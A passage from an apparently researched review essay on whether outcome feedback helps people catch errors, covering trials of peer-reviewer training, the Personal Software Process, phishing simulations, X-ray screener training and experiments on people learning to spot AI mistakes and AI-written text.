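A small lasting gain seems more likely than none. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten trials, reports that reviewers in the two trained groups combined found an average of 3.25 errors, apparently in the third paper, against 2.7 for the controls (confidence interval for the difference: 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane has little confidence in this estimate, which rests on a single trial that lost about a third of its participants. Even if the estimate is right, trained reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the major errors.

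Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. This effect lasted in the self-taught group, where 91% rejected the third paper, compared with 74% of the controls. All three papers deserved rejection, but because the trial included no sound paper, the rejection rates can't be used to distinguish better judgment from greater harshness. The extra errors found are better evidence of skill, although a harsher reviewer may also list more faults.

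In the follow-up analysis *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can favour one group. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. The counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough errors to reject a paper may not list the rest.

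These results do not test outcome feedback. The workshop and the package taught reviewers how to appraise trials in general, with practical exercises. The published description does not mention telling reviewers which of the nine errors they had missed in the first paper. About four in five trainees expected their reviews to improve, but without that information they could not easily check whether their reviews had improved.

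### Editors' ratings do not help

Some journals give their reviewers individual feedback, usually a rating. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* score every review from 1 to 5. Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher (2002) used these scores in two randomised trials, reported in *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews*.

The first trial tested brief written feedback on reviewers with a median score of 3 or lower. Of 51 people, 35 wrote enough reviews to analyse. The average score fell by 0.13 points in the feedback group and rose by 0.16 in the control group. The second trial included reviewers with a median score of 4 or lower, and the editors wrote longer and more supportive comments. Among the 95 people with enough data, scores rose by 0.06 points with feedback and by 0.12 without it. Callaham and colleagues concluded that simple written feedback seems ineffective.

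That conclusion is fair for the feedback they tested, but it does not extend to every kind. The descriptions collected in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) show that the feedback centred on the editor's rating of the review and did not list the flaws the reviewer had overlooked. A reviewer who learns that their review scored 3 out of 5 does not know whether it missed a fatal error or was merely too short. The control group received the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter. A careful reader could compare these with their own report and find specific problems they had missed, so the control group may have had the more useful feedback. The trials were also small. The second was planned to be large enough to detect a difference of half a point, but it could have missed a smaller gain.

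Callaham and colleagues measured the editor's rating, which is only a rough guide to how well someone finds flaws. Callaham had reported earlier that highly rated reviewers found twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones, but ratings also depend on things unrelated to flaws. In an experiment at a large AI conference, described in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people gave higher scores to reviews that the researchers had padded with uninformative text.

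More personal feedback did not raise the ratings either. In another trial at the *Annals*, new reviewers discussed their reports with a senior reviewer, who told them how well they had covered the key elements of a review and what they might have done differently. The 24 who completed the programme did no better afterwards than 22 controls, and both groups' scores gradually fell. Callaham and Schriger (2002), in *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers*, found that a four-hour interactive workshop, for which reviewers prepared by assessing a sample manuscript, had no effect on the quality of their reviews.

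Experience alone does not seem to improve reviewers. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch followed about 1,500 of the journal's reviewers from 1994 to 2008. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011), a summary of their results, reports that across nearly 15,000 reviews, a reviewer's score fell by an average of 0.04 points a year, and only 8% of reviewers improved. At that rate a reviewer would take more than 12 years to lose half a point, so the decline matters less than the lack of improvement. The journal's overall standard held steady because new recruits scored higher than the people they replaced.

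Callaham and McCulloch suggest that reviewers lose either mental sharpness or motivation as they age. Davis finds motivation the more convincing explanation. Readers of his article objected that the scores measure how helpful a review is to the editor, not whether the reviewer judged the paper correctly. A busy professor who spots a paper's fatal flaw but writes only two lines about it may get a poor rating. A simpler reason not to expect much learning is that reviewers get little practice. According to Science News' *Peer review*, the reviewers in an earlier analysis of the data had assessed an average of just over 13 manuscripts each in 14 years, fewer than the number of mammograms a radiologist can read in an hour.

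Journals can improve peer review by adding a reviewer with a skill the others lack, much as a second reader finds more cancers. In the meta-analysis by Bruce and colleagues, adding a statistical reviewer improved the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, while training reviewers did not improve their reports.

### Programmers who log what they missed

A programmer can often discover a missed error within minutes, because the program fails to compile (the computer cannot translate it into a form it can run) or fails a test. The Personal Software Process, which Watts Humphrey developed at the Software Engineering Institute, is a method for learning from these failures. Ferguson, Humphrey and colleagues (1997) describe it as a series of scripts that define each task, with forms for recording the work.

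In the full version of the method, the programmer reads through new code with a checklist before compiling it. The programmer logs every defect found in this review, or later through the compiler or a test, noting its type, when it was introduced, when it was removed and how long it took to fix. The programmer then studies the defects missed in the review and changes the checklist to catch them. For example, someone who keeps forgetting to give variables a starting value would add a check for this, and could drop a check that never helps find a defect.

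The method measures review by its yield, the share of defects made before the first compilation that are also removed before it. If a programmer removes 12 defects before compiling, and compiling and testing later reveal eight more, the yield is 12 out of 20, or 60%. This catch rate is overstated because it leaves out any defect that nobody ever finds.

In *The Personal Software Process*, Will Hayes and James Over (1997) analysed the records of 298 engineers who took the course of that name, in which participants write a series of small programs. They reported a 50% increase in the share of defects removed before compiling. This is a much larger change than any in the trials of peer reviewers, but it is far less certain that feedback caused it.

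The study had no control group. The course gradually adds new practices, and formal reviews begin only partway through, so some of the increase must come from people starting to review their code rather than getting better at it. The engineers were also gaining experience with the exercises. To isolate the effect of the log, researchers would need a second group that wrote the same programs and did the same reviews without analysing its misses. Hayes and Over also worked for the institute that developed the method, and the engineers recorded their own defects.

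Evidence from workplaces has similar weaknesses. Ferguson and colleagues present three company case studies that support the method, but its inventor and employees of the companies were among the authors. In one commercial organisation that adopted parts of the method, the rate at which training carried over to the job was 46.5%. The engineers who applied everything they had been taught became better at detecting defects, but they may have been the most conscientious to begin with.

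There are still good reasons to think a defect log could work. The feedback is fast, hard to dispute, and specific to an error in a particular line. People also tend to repeat their own mistakes, so a lesson from one program is likely to be useful in the next. A checklist may also counteract the problem Daneman and Stainton found with familiar texts, since it makes programmers look for specific errors in code they think they already know.

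### Does experience help people find security bugs?

Compilers and ordinary tests reveal few security vulnerabilities. A program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in, so a programmer may overlook the same weakness for years without finding out.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to inspect a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, as we would expect if they differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before reporting a vulnerability.

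A research paper republished by HackerNoon concludes from several studies that developers can identify certain types of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting (in which an attacker gets a website to run harmful code in other visitors' browsers), but that code review is relatively ineffective at finding security problems overall.

Experience with security problems may be more useful than general experience. Researchers compared 159,254 code reviews from the Chromium web browser project with 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes. Those reviewers had seen real vulnerabilities and how to repair them, which is close to receiving feedback on specific misses. But the comparison is observational, and the project may give reviews of security fixes to its best developers. Files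 with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, possibly because risky changes attract more people.

Reviewers miss other vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for them. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code and then looked again after a prompt about the vulnerability. The prompt helped some of them find it, but many others still could not unless the code made it easy to see how an attack would work. Those the prompt helped had the knowledge and needed a reminder to use it, like the student who wrote "student like", while the others needed to learn what the vulnerability looks like.

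### Specific misses and general ratings

The most promising results come from reviewers who dealt with specific flaws. Programmers who logged the defects they had missed removed more defects before compiling, and Chromium reviewers who had worked on security fixes let fewer vulnerabilities through. Reviewers who received a rating or general advice on their reports did not improve. The *BMJ* training falls in between. It taught people what to look for in a clinical trial but did not tell them what they had missed, and it produced a small gain.

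Reviewers are more likely to revise a report when they get specific comments on it. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that sent peer reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, suggestions about individual remarks in their reports. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. But the system dealt with vague, mistaken or rude remarks and did not point out flaws that the reviewer had overlooked. It also commented on each review only once, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers write better reports next time.

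The difference between feedback on specific misses and general ratings may explain the results, but these studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The programmers got feedback within minutes, repeatedly, while a peer reviewer at the *Annals* might wait a year for the next manuscript. The studies with better results also had weaker designs, and the randomised trials found little or no improvement. A stronger test would give some peer reviewers a list of the planted errors they had missed and others only a score, then send both groups a new paper with some errors and some deliberately sound passages.

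Even a complete list of missed flaws may be less useful to a peer reviewer than to a programmer reviewing their own work. The programmer will probably make the same kinds of mistake again. The peer reviewer's next paper comes from different authors, who may have made different mistakes, so the list will help only if the same kinds of flaw recur.

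## Does security training teach people to spot attacks?

Programmers seemed to benefit from feedback on the specific flaws they had missed. Many employers give their staff the same kind of feedback to protect against phishing. In a phishing attack, someone sends an email that appears to come from a bank, a colleague or the employer, hoping the reader will click a link and then give away a password or install harmful software. Filters don't stop every phishing email, so employees have to spot the rest themselves.

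Airports use practice cases and feedback to train the screeners who look for bombs and weapons in X-ray images of bags. Screeners who practised on X-ray images became much better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, whereas phishing training has barely changed behaviour in large randomised trials.

### A lesson after the click

The usual method against phishing is embedded training. The employer sends its staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a web page that says the email was a test and explains how to recognise the next one. Employees who click therefore learn of their mistake within seconds, during ordinary work. Those who don't click normally get no feedback.

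Early results were encouraging. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru, 2008) tested the method on employees of a Portuguese company and concluded that the good results of laboratory studies held up in a real workplace. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), more than 1,300 employees received up to ten fake emails over a year and had to complete a training course if they failed a test. Failures fell by 52%.

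Neither study had a true control group, which matters because some phishing emails are far more convincing than others. At one American hospital system, 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December would see failures fall by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything. Companies that sell embedded training also advertise improvements, but *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) notes that the industry's report of these gains contains no controlled experiments.

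### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

The two click rates come from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025), which describes the most informative trial so far. For eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent each employee one fake phishing email a month from a set of ten. Employees received the emails in different orders so that the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the email.

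The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw only an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions. In two of these groups the lesson gave general advice, and in the other two it pointed out the warning signs in the email that had fooled the employee.

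The trained employees' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjustment for the email, the month and earlier failures, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (confidence interval 5% to 14%). The table shows the results for six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
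| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training probably helped a little, because the trial was large and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. The benefit could be slightly larger than it looks, since an unexpected error page may have made some people in the control group suspicious. But a reduction of 1.7 percentage points prevents only 17 clicks for every 1,000 emails, and an attacker may need just one. The choice of email mattered far more than the training, and no type of lesson was consistently best.

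### Few employees received a lesson, and fewer read it

Embedded training reaches only the people who fail a test. In the median test, 10% of employees clicked, so about 90% received no lesson. The hospital could not assume that these people didn't need one, because 56% of the staff clicked at least once over the eight months, and hundreds of employees who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

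The four trained groups, nearly 16,000 people in total, received 15,332 lessons, or about one per person in eight months. Most employees paid little attention to them. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. The recorded time was zero in 37% to 51% of visits, depending on the type of lesson, though some of those zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timer. Employees completed only 24% of the lessons, or roughly one for every four people.

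People were no less likely to complete a repeat lesson than a first one, so boredom with the tests is probably not why they left lessons unfinished. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to their work. Laboratory volunteers, by contrast, set time aside for the training (15 minutes in one study), which may be why laboratory results tend to look better.

Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than employees who had received such lessons but finished none. The lesson may work when people take it, or the people who finish lessons may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed a static page had no such advantage. Ho and colleagues regard this as evidence that the interactive lesson taught something, because if carefulness explained the difference, people who finished static pages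 should have done better too.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, whereas they could finish a static page by scrolling to the bottom. Finishing the interactive version may therefore be a stronger sign that someone is careful. Ho and colleagues do not settle the question.

Even if learning caused the whole difference, it would barely change the group's average, because employees completed only a fifth of their lessons. If every employee finished a lesson and gained as much, an email that now fools 31% of its readers would still fool about 27%.

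### Compulsory lessons have not done better

UC San Diego Health required all employees to take a yearly course of videos and quizzes, largely about phishing and similar tricks. If the course gave even temporary protection, employees who had just taken it should have clicked on phishing links less often than those who had taken it many months before. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference. This comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from an employee's first course, since everyone had to take one.

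*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a randomised trial of compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. About 6,000 employees watched video lectures and took a quiz. Another 6,000 did the same and then practised looking for suspicious features in example emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the study ended. Within three months of the training, each person received one fake phishing email.

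The trained employees clicked on 10.5% of these emails and the control group on 9.8%. The trained employees reported 9.7% of the emails to the security team and the control group 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the exercises made no clear difference either. The difficulty of the email again mattered more, with click rates of 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones.

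However, the trial is weaker evidence of no effect than its size suggests. The firm had to train nearly everyone to satisfy its regulators, which left only 462 people for the control group. That group's click rate is therefore uncertain by almost three percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. There was also a sign that training helped more against hard emails than against easy ones, but this is hard to interpret because only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one.

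A summary from CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, appears to describe the same trial. In the summary, employees who did the exercises reported phishing significantly more often than the control group, by 37%, but the difference in the full paper is about 11% and not significant.

Training seems to change what people know. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training of all kinds. Measures such as knowledge and attitudes improved by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. Behaviour improved by only 0.36, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.80. An employer that judges a course by its quiz scores may therefore greatly overestimate how much the course changed behaviour.

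### Reminders and false reassurance

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun even found that embedded training did harm. A large company in Switzerland sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of those who fell for an email, by entering a password or switching on risky features in an attached file, saw a training page that they were free to ignore, while the other half saw nothing. The group with training fell for 2,730 emails, compared with 2,155 in the group without it.

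Some employees may have found the page reassuring. In a questionnaire after the study, which only 151 people completed, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have thought the page meant that the company's defences had blocked a real attack. At the hospital, both groups that received static pages clicked slightly less than the control group, so the harm may depend on how a company presents the page or on what its staff expect.

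Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found a similarly discouraging result in records from 19,341 university employees and 17 fake emails. Employees who clicked on one email, and so received a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are more prone to click. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

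This does not show that the lessons did harm, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson and there is no group who clicked without seeing one to compare them with. The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. A standard model that compares each employee with themselves gives the opposite sign, although the researchers have good reasons to distrust it with so few emails per person.

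Their most telling result is that the tendency to click again was strongest, at about 11 points, when the next email used the same tricks, and weakest, at about 4, when it used none of them. Perhaps the adjustment for people who click on everything does not fully account for people with a particular weakness for, say, offers of money. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with lessons that teach people to recognise a type of attack, because an employee who has just had a lesson about an urgent message from a manager should do best on the next one.

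The wording of the lesson may matter. The tendency to click again almost disappeared after pages that both discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged the reader to report suspicious messages. But the university paired each page with a particular fake email rather than assigning pages at random, so differences between the emails may explain part of the result.

A later Swiss experiment helps explain how a lesson could work even if nobody reads it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Employees in one group who gave away a password received an ordinary embedded lesson. Those in a second group received no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed a test and would have to take a course if they failed again. Those in the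 control group never learned that they had failed.

Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning email. The difference between the lesson and the warning was not significant. People who got the warning clicked on fewer links than those who got the lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder of the threat and that its content adds nothing. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they learned nothing new from the lesson.

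The warning email was close to pure outcome feedback, but it also contained a threat, and copying the manager may have frightened some people more than the reminder helped them. The numbers are also small (the control group's 7.9% was ten people), and six weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

If inattention is the main problem, a prompt at the right moment should help more than a lesson afterwards. The earlier Swiss study tested this by placing a short warning above some of the fake emails. In groups of equal size, employees fell for 998 emails with the warning and 2,994 without it. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because the company put these warnings only on its test emails and some employees may have worked that out. Still, it suggests that many people who fall for phishing could recognise it but were not looking for it.

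### Airport screeners practise on thousands of bags

An airport screener has a few seconds to decide whether a bag needs a search. In training programs, screeners judge X-ray images of bags, some with a dangerous object inside, and learn after each decision whether they were right. Adaptive programs also show harder images as the screener improves.

Schwaninger and Hofer (2004), in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, followed 72 screeners at Zurich Airport who used such a program, X-Ray Tutor, for six months. The training library combined images of 64 home-made bombs with bags at 16 levels of difficulty, and included each bag with and without the bomb. Screeners first saw each bomb in an easy bag, then in more cluttered ones.

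After each decision, the program displayed one of four messages, for a catch, a miss, a false alarm or a correct pass. The screener could then open a window with a labelled X-ray image and a photograph of the bomb. This feedback showed the screener what a missed object looked like and which harmless objects resembled it.

The researchers tested the screeners four times, without feedback and always with bombs they had not seen in training. After an average of 28 sessions of 20 minutes, discrimination (d′) had risen by 71%. For example, a screener with a d′ of 1.9 who raises false alarms on 10% of harmless bags catches about 73% of bombs. If d′ rises by 71% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the screener catches about 98%.

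The study is unusually convincing because it rules out two other explanations for the improvement. It measured d′, so screeners could not have raised their scores merely by flagging more bags. Four groups took the tests in different orders, so an easy final test cannot explain the gain either. The screeners also became faster at finding bombs but hardly any faster at clearing harmless bags, which suggests that they had learned what bombs look like and were not just getting quicker at the task.

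It is less certain how much of the gain came from the training. No group of screeners took the tests without training, so experience at work and familiarity with the tests may have contributed. The 52 screeners who trained the most, with 31 sessions on average, improved by 84%. This is consistent with practice helping, but keen screeners may both train more and learn faster. Zurich Airport paid for the research, and Schwaninger had described computer-based training in the aviation press as "a powerful tool", so a replication by people without an interest in the training's success would be valuable.

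Screeners' visual abilities probably matter as well. The task is harder when other objects cover the bomb, the bag is cluttered or the bomb lies at an unusual angle. On a test before the training, the average d′ was about 1.9, but screeners typically differed from the average by 0.7 to 1.0. None of them had received special bomb-detection training, so some of this spread may reflect aptitude, although differences in experience would also contribute. An airport could therefore gain something by choosing its screeners carefully as well as training them.

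### More practice, and feedback on correct decisions

The Zurich screeners received far more feedback than the hospital employees. If each image took 15 seconds, including the feedback, a screener would have judged more than 2,000 images.

| | Ho and colleagues, phishing | Schwaninger and Hofer, X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback per person | About one lesson in eight months | Roughly 2,000 images in six months |
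| Time spent | Usually under ten seconds per lesson | More than nine hours |
| Feedback on correct decisions | None | After every catch and correct pass |
| Harmless items with feedback | None | Half the training library |
| How researchers measured the result | Unannounced emails during work | Tests on a computer |
| Untrained control group | Yes | No |

The lack of harmless items is a serious limitation of embedded training. A person who only hears about missed attacks may learn to distrust all email. Most of the trials could not detect this because they did not count false alarms, such as genuine messages that employees ignored or reported. They also counted every employee who did not click as a success, including those who never read the email. In the study by Hydari and colleagues, recipients opened only 35% of the emails for which the university tracked opening.

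The first Swiss study included some feedback on correct decisions. Employees at the company could report suspicious emails with a button. Some always learned whether the email they reported was malicious, while others heard back only if it was harmless. Employees who received confirmation of a correct report later reported more emails. But the researchers counted anyone who had reported only harmless emails as not having received confirmation, whichever group they had started in, so the people being compared may have differed from the start. Reporting more emails also doesn't show that employees judged them better. Across the company, nearly half of the reported emails that were not part of the test were harmless.

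A small amount of practice with both phishing and legitimate emails does not guarantee better discrimination either. In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024), 593 people recruited online judged emails before, during and after a training phase of 40 emails, earning a point for each correct answer. Phishing emails made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the training phase. This share had no significant effect on how much discrimination (d′) changed, but people who had seen more phishing became more willing to flag emails afterwards. Taking away a point for each wrong answer made no significant difference. An earlier paper by the same group, *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), reports that detailed feedback helped participants more than outcome feedback alone.

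Forty emails are very few compared with 2,000 X-ray images, so employees might still learn to recognise phishing with hours of labelled practice. They would probably gain less than the screeners, though. A bomb has parts that a screener can learn to recognise even when the design is new. The hardest phishing emails contain few warning signs and closely resemble the messages staff receive every day, and attackers can change their methods once people learn to spot the old ones. Screeners also spend their shifts looking for threats, whereas office workers open emails to answer them.

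Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured the results. The Zurich screeners knew they were taking a test, and half of the test bags contained a bomb. The hospital employees did not know when a test would come. Phishing training also looks better when the trainees are volunteers who know researchers are watching, so X-ray training might look worse if researchers measured it during ordinary shifts. Airports can do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of dangerous objects into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags.

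## Do people learn to catch AI errors when they are told the outcome?

The Zurich screeners saw the right answer after each of thousands of cases. People who review AI output seldom get that kind of practice, even in experiments. The evidence on whether it would help comes from a few short experiments and from a comparison of older studies that revealed the outcomes with older studies that did not.

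### Studies with feedback and studies without it

The 74 studies that Berger and colleagues reexamined come from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which examined when people and AI systems do better together than apart. It measured human-AI synergy, which is positive if the pair outperforms whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a person working alone judges 70% of cases correctly and an AI system judges 80% correctly. If the person scores 76% with the system's help, the person has improved but the synergy is negative, because accepting every AI answer would have scored 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues found negative synergy on average.

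Only 10 of the studies told participants the right answers. The participants' tasks included screening X-ray images of baggage, predicting whether offenders would reoffend and translating computer code. Berger and colleagues estimated the synergy with and without this feedback. They did the same for the conditions in which the AI system explained its answers. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.

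| Experimental conditions | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may make wrong answers more persuasive to people who never learn the outcome, while people who see outcomes can learn which explanations to believe. This would account for the gap between the last two rows, which Berger and colleagues estimate at 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI system gave no explanations, feedback was not clearly associated with synergy.

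The comparison is only suggestive. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more suitable AI systems. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the results still pointed in the same direction. But the intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, and the estimate for feedback combined with explanations is based on only 24 of the 370 results, from at most four studies.

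Synergy also differs from the catch rate. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a person who overrules it too often can improve the pair's score by overruling it less, without catching any more errors. Berger and colleagues found something similar in trial-by-trial data from three studies. Where participants had informative signals, they came to agree more with an AI system that performed better than they did. This learning is useful, but it doesn't necessarily help a reviewer find the AI's remaining errors.

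### Recognising text that an AI model wrote

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to two feedback groups, although the task was to spot AI authorship rather than errors. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One group learned after every choice which passage was which, while the other saw only a summary of their results at the end.

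Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time (confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those who did not. Guessing would give 50%. Every pair contained exactly one AI passage, so participants could not score better just by being more suspicious. Their ability to tell the passages apart, measured by d′, was about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without, using the formula for a choice between two items, √2 × z(share correct).

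Both values are low, but the 65.1% includes the first few pairs, before anyone had learned much. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair and so more than doubled over the session. The other group did not improve. Frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used it, so they had apparently learned little from ordinary exposure to AI text.

Much of the learning seems to have been giving up the mistaken idea that the more readable passage was the human one. Participants tended to assume this, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when the human passage seemed more readable as when the AI passage did. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so the habit weakened but did not disappear.

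A few people in the group without feedback were wrong much more often than chance. They could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but had the labels reversed. Being told a few outcomes is enough to correct that mistake, which may help explain why people given feedback improved so quickly. Learning a new cue would probably take longer.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. But in the group without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and people did worse than chance on the answers they felt surest of. This problem largely disappeared in the feedback group. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' confidence barely changed, but they had seen their results only once before the second round, after three tasks. Perhaps people need to be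 told they were wrong many times, soon after each judgment, before they adjust how sure they feel.

The experiment used one language model on its most predictable setting, and some of its output was easy to recognise as AI-written once a reader knew what to look for. In one example, a mushroom expert's monologue starts sentence after sentence with "I love". A newer model may not repeat itself this way. Style is also a poor guide to accuracy, so a reader who has learned to recognise AI prose is not necessarily better at noticing false claims in it.

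### Learning how far to trust an AI system

A reviewer can sometimes catch an error without recognising the flaw itself, by learning when a particular AI system tends to be wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, isolated this kind of learning in an experiment with 200 people. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and the system's stated confidence in it. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking more closely at them could not help.

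The answer counted as right in half of the 50 trials, on average. Each participant saw one of four versions of the system, which differed in what the stated confidence meant.

| Stated confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| A fair guide | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

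Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the stated confidence was a fair guide, they caught 52% of the wrong answers at first and 82% by the end. The share of right answers they wrongly rejected fell from 28% to 10%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. The experiment took most people around nine minutes.

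The average for the reversed signal combines participants who learned the pattern with many who did not. In that group, 44% had not learned it, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people update their trust. It works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. If c is the system's stated confidence and v is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right, then:

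log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Here b is the participant's general trust in the system, and w is the weight they give to its stated confidence. If w is negative, they treat high confidence as a warning. Once the outcome is known, the participant's error δ is 1 − v if the answer was right and −v if it was wrong. Both quantities then move in proportion to that error:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × δ

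new w = w + (learning rate for w) × δ × log-odds(c)

Typical starting values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. With these values, a participant who sees a stated confidence of 90% puts the chance of a right answer at about 89%. If the answer is wrong, that one outcome would lower w to about −0.29 among people who mastered the reversed signal, whose learning rate for w after a wrong answer was 0.50. Among those who never mastered it, the rate was 0.015 and w would fall only to 0.66. The model predicts 75% of people's choices, a fairly good fit, but it does not explain why some people are so much slower to change their minds.

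Conditions at work are less favourable for learning than in this experiment, where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner would have scored 97%. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants saw many errors, and they saw each outcome immediately. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes are late or missing. They also point out that participants could not check the answers themselves, as reviewers often can.

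People seem to adjust more cautiously when they have no such number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted each time whether it would succeed. Each person saw the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

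Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool worked as well for the bidders as it had in the demonstration, using it would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore moved in the right direction, but they fell by only 6 cents when the demonstration would have justified a drop of 20. The average bid did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones. A reviewer needs to know which outputs to distrust as well as how many, and we can't tell from average bids whether participants had learned which ones.

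### Programmers after a failure they could see

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to real review, because participants had to find defects in code that an AI agent had just written. They resolved nearly twice the share of silent defects after seeing their first-round results, and recordings of their work suggest that their testing improved. They tested something the task specifically required in 62.9% of attempts, up from 50.0%, and a test exposed the defect in 57.1% of attempts, up from 41.7%. Neither of these increases was statistically significant by itself, but the increases in defects recognised and resolved were.

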